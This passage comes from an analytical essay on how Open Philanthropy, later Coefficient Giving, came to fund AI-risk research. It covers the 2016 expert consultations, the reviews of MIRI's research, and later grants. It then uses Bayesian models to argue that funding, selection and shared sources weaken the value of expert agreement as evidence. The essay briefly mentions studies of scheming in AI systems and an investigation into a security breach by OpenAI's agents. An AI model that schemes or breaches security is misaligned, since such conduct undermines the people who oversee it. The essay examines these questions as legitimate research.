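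Karnofsky thought his social circle had been "a relatively minor" factor in his change of mind. In the personal account that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he wrote that he had come across some people's views through Beckstead, who knew the effective altruism community much better than he did. His other housemates sympathized with the community but were not closely involved in it, and he had little social contact with its other members.

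This seems to conflict with the April post, where he wrote that many of the staff, including himself, had many social ties in the community. The two statements may be compatible, because in September he was leaving out people he had first met as GiveWell donors or supporters. But the technical advisers behind his timeline were also his friends, so if his social circle is defined more broadly, it was important to at least one premise.

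He had once been more suspicious of his own tastes. When he first met people from this community, he enjoyed how they reasoned explicitly and used formal tools such as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But he suspected that he and they both gave too much weight to arguments in this style, and he tried to become more like people with conventional achievements. He later gave this up because those people's ideas did not seem more useful for the funder's goals.

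### The search for critics in 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report described "fairly extensive attempts" to find people with sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. The staff already accepted the weaker claim that the risks might never materialize. They published notes from conversations with the senior computer scientists Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. They also had other conversations without publishing the notes, went to the Puerto Rico conference, and read the discussion of *Superintelligence* at Edge.org.

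The staff found the critics' arguments largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the strongest version of the argument for AI risk. For example, some had discussed conscious machines driven by negative emotions, when the concern was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal. Russell's point is sound, since people could still give the wrong goals to machines that feel no hatred. But he was himself involved in the dispute and shared Bostrom's concern.

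For a fuller discussion of the objections, the staff referred readers to a collection of objections and replies by Muehlhauser. He worked for GiveWell by then but had not written the collection as part of his job. The staff agreed with much of it but had not examined it closely. The fullest answer the funder could offer critics therefore came from MIRI's former director, and a critic might have chosen different objections or put them more forcefully.

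The staff themselves raised some of the best objections in the cause report. They pointed out that narrower AI, such as a system that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world so much that the risks would look quite different by the time fully general AI arrived. They also repeated Karnofsky's argument that people might build advanced tools before agents. They still concluded that extreme uncertainty was a reason to prepare because the possible harm was so large. An objection that made a catastrophe only somewhat less likely would not have changed that conclusion.

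The search could have found a decisive argument if somebody had already worked one out. It was less able to find objections that nobody had developed, and few people had studied the subject closely enough to develop any.

### The 25 conversations of 2016

In the couple of months before the May announcement, the staff contacted AI and machine learning researchers they did not already have strong relationships with, making a particular effort to find skeptics. By the announcement, they had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of these were with senior researchers at private laboratories or tenure-track academics, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at leading departments and laboratories.

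Karnofsky reported that the staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected. They spoke to a couple of highly skeptical researchers, and a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers they spoke to did not seem to have spent much time or energy on the risks. Those who had views mostly supported the funder's views and goals, though Karnofsky cautioned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written. The conversations made the staff slightly more confident in the cause.

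The ten conversations that had not taken place could change this picture a lot. If "a couple" means two, strong skeptics were 8% of the 25 researchers. If the other ten were also strong skeptics, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. The true figure was probably well below that, since some of the ten may have been busy or slow to reply. But the prominent researchers who declined were exactly the kind of people the staff were looking for.

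A more serious limitation was that so few of the researchers had thought about the subject. Suppose that one in ten researchers who have studied AI risk closely knows a strong objection to the funder's case. Someone who talks to 25 such researchers has a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of meeting at least one who knows it. If only five of the 25 have studied the subject, and the others don't know the objection, the chance falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

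The sample was not random either. The researchers the staff wanted to reach were generally within a couple of degrees of separation of people the staff knew. The staff also planned to fund AI researchers, which may have made some of the 25 more agreeable. Because the conversations were confidential, outsiders could not judge whether the staff had answered the skeptics.

The conversations were a better test of Karnofsky's 2012 theory that AI researchers had strong unpublished counterarguments. If most of the field had known such an argument, the staff would almost certainly have heard it. They could also have learned if researchers expected Open Philanthropy's plans to do harm.

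In his 2017 talk, Dewey said the people the staff had consulted disagreed widely about the alignment problem. Some thought engineers would solve it in the ordinary course of making AI useful. Others saw many unsolved problems that nobody knew how to approach. Most AI and machine learning researchers were somewhere in between. Dewey argued that building a research field made sense either way, because it would be a pretty good outcome if the problems turned out to be easier than expected. By this reasoning, hearing from more people who expected engineers to solve the problem would have done little to change the funder's plans.

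### How the staff reviewed MIRI's research

The staff checked MIRI itself most thoroughly. They believed that technical experts could best judge technical work, and had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants only because an expert panel would choose among the applicants. For their review, they asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. They also asked it to favor work by newer staff, which would show what an additional researcher might contribute. Older work might have included collaborations with Christiano, who would be one of the reviewers.

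Four of the five papers were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Someone who has seen many digits of pi but has not calculated a distant one should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5. Yet the digit follows from mathematics, so a reasoner who fully obeyed the usual rules of logic and probability would already be certain of it. MIRI wanted a theory for reasoners with limited time to think. The remaining paper was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself, which is difficult because Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about its own consistency.

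Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four works that MIRI had written up. The staff also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and asked the staff to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, and both had worked with MIRI before. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss the results.

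The two groups of reviewers had different tasks, as shows an email from Beckstead that Soares (2016) published, along with MIRI's replies, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Beckstead wanted the outside reviewers to judge how reasonable, novel and difficult the work was, and how much it added to the understanding of reasoning. He left the technical advisers to judge whether it would help reduce AI risk. The reviewers with the fewest ties to the funder were therefore not asked about that, or about whether the risk was real.

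### What the reviewers thought

Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After the discussion, the staff thought that all of it together was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought such a student would be substantially more productive with supervision.

The main exception was the paper on self-reference, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual program that updates itself.

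Both advisers who reviewed this paper had doubts about its relevance. One expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, using formal proof only where it helped, and added that people might build tool AIs that were not agents at all. Karnofsky had lost confidence in that last argument partly because he saw no AI researcher using it, but this adviser now had. The other adviser thought there was room for legitimate disagreement and considered the paper about as promising as other proposed research on AI safety.

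The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made AI such a high priority for the funder. The staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research they might support. They considered the second conclusion particularly tentative.

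Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. The staff noted that he had thought about the relevant topics longer than the others had, and suggested that he might understand the value alignment problem more deeply. His past work with MIRI could have given him a better understanding of its ideas, made him more favorable to them, or both.

### MIRI's reply

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. But it thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers on logical uncertainty, because these had led directly to logical induction, a more important result that MIRI was still writing up.

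Soares explained how the two papers were connected to the more general result. One paper gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, as with the digits of pi. The simple versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and MIRI's researchers found the more general result while trying to combine their advantages. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. The outside reviewers judged the two papers without seeing the more general result.

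Soares had also sent Beckstead his predictions before the reviews began. He gave the paper on logical relationships a 20% chance of a good response from outside reviewers, a 60% chance of "meh" and a 20% chance of a bad one. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good response, but it impressed the reviewers most. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the paper on patterns incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in its proofs, and MIRI published clarifications.

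MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviewers' reactions are weak evidence about its progress. Soares believed the paper on logical relationships was a real step forward, yet he gave it an 80% chance of a less than good response. If an unimportant paper had a 95% chance of such a response, the response would be only about 1.2 times as likely for an unimportant paper as for an important one.

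In comments he wrote before the review, Yudkowsky said he expected the methods that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think the solution obvious. Some good ideas do look obvious afterwards. But if MIRI should expect unimpressed reviewers when its work is going well, it is hard to see how any review could count against it. The funder would need other evidence, such as whether researchers elsewhere used the results.

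Soares traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two beliefs. He thought aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than the advisers expected. He also thought it would be easier than they expected for basic research to change which kind of transformative AI arrived first. He told the adviser who expected AI to use rules of thumb that such rules probably will not work well if they approximate a method that does not work. AI has since developed mainly through deep learning, as the advisers thought it might, but this does not settle whether such systems can be made safe without the understanding Soares wanted.

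### Accepting the problem without the solution

If the staff had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, they would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. They thought they could justify any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and settled on $500,000.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, so the negative assessment might be wrong. The grant would probably increase the number of researchers interested in AI risk and the variety of their approaches. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety measures, which might make it good at finding their flaws. MIRI's senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work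 explaining and publicizing the value alignment problem.

Open Philanthropy accepted MIRI's statement of the problem but largely rejected its proposed solution. This is the best evidence that Karnofsky and his staff did not simply defer to MIRI. They published an unflattering assessment of the organization, which several of them knew well, and gave it a third of the money it could have received.

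But the funder did not review the statement of the problem in a similar way. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes three kinds of alignment research: making systems reliable, giving them a better approximation of human values, and limiting the damage when either effort falls short. All five works under review came from MIRI's research on reliability, so even a very favorable review would have revealed little about how hard it is to specify human values. All four advisers already took accident risk seriously enough to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that same summer. People who accept a problem can be excellent judges of a proposed solution, but they have less reason to look for signs that the problem is not serious. The funder could have paid researchers with no ties to MIRI or FHI to spend 100 hours on the accident argument, as Dewey did on MIRI's agenda, and then write the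 best case against it.

The staff also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of presenting the problem had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. This offers another explanation for the lack of endorsements that had troubled Karnofsky in 2012, since some researchers may have disliked the people making the argument without objecting to the argument itself.

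## How grants select and shape the researchers who later agree

Few of the AI researchers whom Open Philanthropy's staff consulted in 2016 had thought much about the risks. The organization spent the next ten years paying people to think about them, and many of those people now share its concern. Grants could have led to this agreement in four ways:

- People who already agree may be more likely to apply.
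- The funder may prefer applicants who agree with it.
- Grantees may read the same books and work with the same colleagues.
- People who come to doubt the risk may lose money, keep quiet or leave the field.

Books and colleagues can change what people believe. But a field can also come to agree without anyone changing their mind, because of who applies, who is selected and who leaves.

### The grants of 2015 to 2020

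In August 2015 Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million of Elon Musk's money that the Future of Life Institute was awarding to AI researchers. The competition funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says that Dario Amodei helped the staff read the first-round proposals and that the staff later attended the panel meeting that decided the awards. The winners included Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, Paul Christiano and Stuart Russell. Others came from outside AI safety, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions.

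Open Philanthropy disclosed many personal ties to the competition. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run it and was a friend of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the funder's decision. Five applicants had worked at FHI or held associate positions there. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

More grants followed, all but one of them larger:

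| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| 2017 | FHI | £1.6 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 |
| 2018 | FHI | £13.3 million |
| February 2019, with an addition that November | MIRI | $2,652,500 |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 |

The Berkeley center's founder was Russell, who had already told GiveWell about his concerns in 2014.

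OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership, in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) hoped this would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

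Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017 mainly because of one very positive review of logical induction, a result MIRI was still writing up during the 2016 review. The reviewer was a highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. A committee set the amount of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

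Open Philanthropy gave a much smaller grant of $100,000 over two years, through MIRI, to AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Luke Muehlhauser had relied on when he reviewed AI timelines. Open Philanthropy had first supported the project in December 2016, and was now funding one of its own sources of evidence.

### Coefficient's share of the money

Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

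Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding is hard to calculate because some grants are private and AI companies pay for much of their own safety research. Comparing Coefficient with one other large funder gives a rough upper limit, since including more donors would lower its share. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Coefficient provided about 85% of the two organizations' combined total that year. Longview's published total then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If Longview continues at that pace and Coefficient spends $1 billion, Coefficient's share of the combined total will fall to about 74%.

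In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But a grant applicant who has to persuade Coefficient's staff may not care much which donor the money comes from.

Much of the money now goes to bringing people into the field. Asya, a member of one grantmaking team, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI. Its largest grantees include MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. The team also funds many university groups.

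### People who already agree

To learn how much of the agreement predates the grant applications, someone would need to record applicants' views before they apply and compare them with the views of similar researchers who do not apply. The available evidence is less direct, but it suggests that many people become interested in AI risk long before they need a grant.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were working on the long-term future or considering it. On average they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, according to Rose, who ran the survey. Some of them received grants years later. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. According to Asya, he then studied machine learning to prepare for a career in AI safety, and began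 research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant came too late to explain his original concern, but Bostrom's book might explain it, so his agreement with the 2016 case is still not independent of FHI.

Applicants can also drop out before anyone judges them. In the Future of Life Institute's competition, some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had made applying less worthwhile, and that this partly explained why the winning projects included so little work on deep learning. People who were already worried about AI risk probably had more reason to stay in.

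### A funder's preference for agreement

Outsiders could detect a preference for agreement by checking whether applicants who doubted the risk did worse than others with proposals of similar quality. They usually cannot make this comparison, because funders keep rejected proposals confidential, as the Future of Life Institute did.

The public record contains some signs of such a preference. Open Philanthropy praised OpenAI's leaders as value-aligned, and it listed MIRI's "value alignment with us" among its reasons for the 2017 grant. The reviewer who helped change its mind also had to meet three conditions, one of which was an interest in AI safety. That condition made sense for judging whether MIRI's work would help, but it excluded researchers who thought the whole subject was a distraction.

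Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite doubting its methods, and thought the Future of Life Institute's panel had favored neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. Open Philanthropy seems to have cared more about whether grantees took the problem seriously than whether they shared its preferred solution.

An organization that wants to reduce accident risk can reasonably favor researchers who are concerned about it, since someone who thinks the risk is imaginary may not work hard to reduce it. But if the staff choose grantees partly for their concern, finding out later that those grantees are concerned adds very little information.

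### Shared books, courses and colleagues

A randomized trial would be the easiest way to measure the effect of joining the field. A fellowship could survey its applicants, choose at random among those it considers equally good, and survey all of them again a year later. If the fellows became more worried about AI than the applicants who were not chosen, the fellowship probably caused the difference. Coefficient has instead asked people what influenced their careers.

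In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four influences they considered most important. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that its capacity-building team was funding. University groups were the most common answer at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, 4% named Bostrom's, and 3% named FHI, so at most 18% named any of those three.

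These figures probably understate how far MIRI's and FHI's ideas spread. A student who reads *Superintelligence* in a reading group may credit the group without mentioning Bostrom. In the 2020 survey, which included explicit questions about 34 organizations, texts and groups, FHI and the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the seven most influential items across several measures. People can also pick up an argument from friends. On one measure, respondents gave about 30% of the credit to conversations and other direct contact with particular people, and 15% to books, blog posts and other texts.

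Neither survey measured beliefs about AI risk. Rose and colleagues mostly invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good, so the respondents were not a random sample of the field. The surveys are strong evidence that funded programs affected careers, but weaker evidence that the programs made people believe the accident argument.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities sustain a single community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they also noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk coming to think alike. Their study is mainly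 descriptive, so it cannot show how many people would have held different views outside that community.

Campos and Schiff point out that researchers and policymakers still use concepts that MIRI and FHI emphasized, including agents, corrigibility and alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. Researchers can use this vocabulary without accepting MIRI's or FHI's conclusions, but it affects which questions seem natural to ask.

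Funding may also concentrate research on a few topics. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network by studying its internal parts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders can move many researchers toward one method without changing anyone's opinion of the risk.

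### People who stop agreeing

Suppose a field starts with 50 people who think AI could cause a catastrophe and 50 who doubt it. Each year 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters leave. After three years about 36 believers and 17 doubters remain, so the share of believers has risen from 50% to 68% although nobody has changed their mind. The doubters may leave because they find other work more important, even if nobody penalizes them for their doubts.

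To measure this effect in AI safety, researchers would have to track people who left, and Coefficient's surveys mostly missed them. Rose says that the 2020 data are mainly about "success stories" and include very little about people who started toward such work and then turned away.

Researchers who stay in the field could also be penalized for dissent. One could look for this by comparing signed opinions with anonymous ones, or by checking whether grantees who become more skeptical lose their funding more often than equally productive colleagues. An organization that gets half its budget from one funder has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the funder never asks for loyalty. Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too much of a grantee's income, and admitted in 2017 that it was less comfortable with how much its other AI grantees relied on its funding than with how much OpenAI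 did.

Personal ties give people even more to lose from a quarrel. Transformer describes researchers, grantmakers and company employees in the San Francisco Bay Area who work in the same buildings, share homes and date one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient, where Christiano's spouse is a senior AI adviser. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

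The best direct testimony about pressure on researchers concerns a company, not a philanthropic funder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there thought claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Pressure on researchers at companies may therefore work against the view that Open Philanthropy favored.

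### What drug research can teach about sponsorship

Medicine has much better measurements of how results vary with who funds the research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reached favorable conclusions, 67% of the sponsored ones would have.

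The usual checks of study methods could not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still influence the result by choosing a weak comparison treatment or a favorable measure of success. A funder of AI safety research could similarly influence the evidence by choosing which questions to fund. If it pays many people to look for deceptive behavior in AI systems and few to look for reasons why such behavior might be rare, the published evidence will look more worrying, even if every experiment is sound.

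But we cannot apply Cochrane's ratios to AI safety. The reviewers could compare sponsored studies with many that had no industry money, whereas few AI safety researchers have no link to Coefficient, its grantees or an AI company. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while nobody can check an opinion about a future catastrophe that way. And a drug company earns money from a favorable result, but Coefficient does not sell safety research and could move its money to another cause if AI risk turned out to be small. Its staff have a different kind of interest, because their reputations and careers are invested in the subject.

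A better comparison for the problem of shared conviction comes from researchers quoted in Transformer, who see a parallel between studies of scheming in AI systems and studies of language in apes about 50 years ago. They think close-knit researchers with a sincere concern can read too much into an AI system's behavior, as earlier researchers did with apes. They still take the risk of scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

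### Hoffman's criticism

A month after the OpenAI grant, Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argued in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017) that Open Philanthropy was using trust as a substitute for results. He compared effective altruism to a three-year-old who covers her own behavior chart with stickers. GiveWell had earned trust by carefully predicting how much good charities would do, but as far as Hoffman could tell, nobody had checked the predictions. GiveWell measured its own impact by counting visitors to its website and the money donors gave on its advice. Open Philanthropy then used that trust to enter fields where outsiders could check even less, and finally to buy a seat on OpenAI's board.

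Hoffman took AI risk seriously. He agreed with the funder that openness could be dangerous once AI became very powerful, and he thought the grant might be a small improvement. It worried him that the money went to an organization where Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law was a leading researcher, but this was not his main objection. He wanted funders to wait for results before taking on more responsibility, and to give more power to capable people outside effective altruism.

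One commenter replied that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning, which let readers judge its decisions. The commenter conceded that readers who judge only by what seems sensible to their community are vulnerable to groupthink. Hoffman answered that making work easy to audit is not the same as auditing it. Another commenter defended GiveWell's decision not to analyze malaria rates after a charity distributed bed nets, arguing that those rates change for many reasons and that randomized trials had already shown that the nets work.

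That defense does not apply to AI, because no trials show that a grant to a safety researcher prevents a catastrophe. Campos and Schiff explain that donors in this field have to rely on indirect indicators, and that their choice of indicators depends on their existing beliefs. Coefficient used its surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, and counted a grant as more successful if it helped bring promising people into the field. This is a fair way to evaluate recruitment, but the reasoning would be circular if the funder then treated the recruits' agreement as confirmation that it had chosen the right cause.

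### Disagreement among grantees

The funder's defenders can point to much disagreement among the people it pays. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that many early grantees disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies, and that the funder saw this as an advantage. It funded one group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and another, at RAND, that found the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views.

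Some of the disagreements are bitter. According to Campos and Schiff, one part of the field wants a pause in the development of advanced AI, while another hopes that better language models will do much of the safety research. Critics of the OpenAI grant think it sped up a dangerous race, but its defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that Open Philanthropy at least gained some influence over safety.

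These disputes are good evidence that grantees can contradict the funder without losing its support. But people who argue over a pause usually agree that AI could be catastrophic, so their arguments don't test that belief. The two pathogen studies are more useful because they bear on whether misuse risk is real and how soon it might matter.

Coefficient has also paid for criticism of the field's habits. It is the main funder of Transformer, whose article on insularity warns that ideas in AI safety do not get enough scrutiny. Coefficient would be unlikely to support such an outlet if it wanted only praise. But the article is mostly about how researchers work, and it largely leaves the case for worrying about AI unexamined.

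Many prominent researchers, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, held their views before Open Philanthropy funded any work on AI risk, which is the best reply to the charge that money bought agreement. Grants cannot have caused these opinions, though they helped such people hire and teach others. But early agreement may still come from a common source, as Hobbhahn's did, and then it is not independent even if no grant was involved.

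### New donors

For now, even organizations that investigate AI companies may depend heavily on Coefficient's funding. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million Coefficient grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could change this. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees may also become large donors, although they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. These donors may choose other causes, such as global health, but if even a small part of the money goes to AI safety, a researcher who disagrees with Coefficient will have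 more places to apply for funding.

The new donors, however, would have ties to the 2016 case. Anthropic's founders include Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who advised Karnofsky on it, and Daniela Amodei, who was engaged to Karnofsky when Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI. The founders also own a large part of Anthropic, whose value may depend on what safety researchers find.

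## How much an agreeing voice adds when people share a source

Researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded may agree with its 2016 case because they examined the argument, because they took it from the same books, or because people who disagreed went elsewhere. In each situation, probability theory measures the strength of their agreement as evidence by how much more likely a person is to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

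### Independent opinions

Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. We update the odds on new evidence by multiplying them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

If a researcher checks claims of this kind and agrees with 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

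A second researcher of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, but only if the two opinions are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one opinion does not help us predict the other. Two good researchers can meet this condition and still agree often, because both tend to be right. A shared teacher or book violates it, because it gives them a reason to agree even when the claim is false.

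If each researcher agrees with a claim with probability *p* when it is true and *q* when it is false, one researcher's agreement has a likelihood ratio of *L* = *p*/*q*. If *n* researchers are conditionally independent, they all agree with probability *pⁿ* when the claim is true and *qⁿ* when it is false, so the combined ratio is *Lⁿ*. With ten researchers and *L* = 4, the odds increase by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, and a 10% probability becomes 99.999%, even though each researcher is wrong about one claim in five. The near-certainty comes almost entirely from the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

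### People who may repeat the source

Now suppose that all ten have read the same influential book. Each reader repeats the book's conclusion unchecked with probability *d*. Otherwise the reader checks it, and then agrees with probability *p* if it is true and *q* if it is false. A reader's agreement therefore has the likelihood ratio

(*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*) / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2 as before, the ratio for a reader who is equally likely to repeat or to check is (0.5 + 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.5. The last column of the table starts from a 10% chance that the book's conclusion is true, which already takes the book itself into account.

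| Chance that a reader only repeats the book | Ratio for one agreeing reader | Ratio for ten | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | about 1,000,000 | 99.999% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.9 | 17% |

A reader who disagrees must have checked, because someone who only repeats the book cannot disagree with it. A dissenting opinion therefore divides the odds by 4, however common repetition is. When *d* is 0.9, it takes about 22 agreeing readers to cancel one dissenter. If nine readers agree and one disagrees, the combined ratio is about 0.44, so the ten opinions together count against the claim.

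Outsiders rarely know how much repetition there has been, and even a small suspicion of it makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that all ten readers checked for themselves, but sees a 1% chance that *d* was 0.9 for everyone. If the book is wrong, ten readers who checked would all endorse it about once in ten million times, while ten readers with *d* at 0.9 would all endorse it 43% of the time. So if the ten are unanimous and wrong, repetition is almost certainly the reason. Their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of about 26, compared with about a million if all ten were certain to have checked.

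### Groups that people join because they agree

Selection can weaken the evidence from agreement even if everyone has checked the claim carefully. Suppose people who agree are *k* times as likely to be in the group as people who disagree. Among people in general, the share who agree is *p* if the claim is true and *q* if it is false. Within the group, these shares rise to *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*) and *kq*/(*kq* + 1 − *q*), and the likelihood ratio for one agreeing member is the first share divided by the second.

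When *k* is 10, with the same *p* and *q*, about 98% of the group will agree if the claim is true, but so will 71% if it is false. Each agreeing member then multiplies the odds by only 1.37, and ten multiply them by about 23. Most members would believe the claim either way, so an observer learns little from finding that most of them do.

Dissent becomes more informative. If the claim is true, only about 2% of the group will disagree, compared with 29% if it is false, so one dissenter lowers the claim's odds about twelvefold instead of fourfold. This would not apply to a critic the group had recruited for their dissent.

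The selection does not have to be deliberate. In the earlier example of a field that lost 10% of its believers and 30% of its doubters each year, believers were 2.1 times as likely as doubters to remain after three years. That alone lowers the ratio for an agreeing member from 4 to 2.6.

Copying and selection can also occur together. If half the people in the wider population repeat the source and the group then selects for agreement with *k* = 10, the ratio falls to about 1.05, and ten agreeing members would multiply the odds by only 1.7. To estimate *k* for a real field, we would need to know what people outside it think, including those who left or never applied.

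### Forecasts with shared errors

When experts forecast a date, agreement is a matter of degree, and the useful question is how far their errors go in the same direction. Let the errors of *n* forecasters each have variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, whereas the average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. The two are equal when

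*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This *m* is the effective number of independent forecasters. As *n* grows, *m* approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They found that such upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

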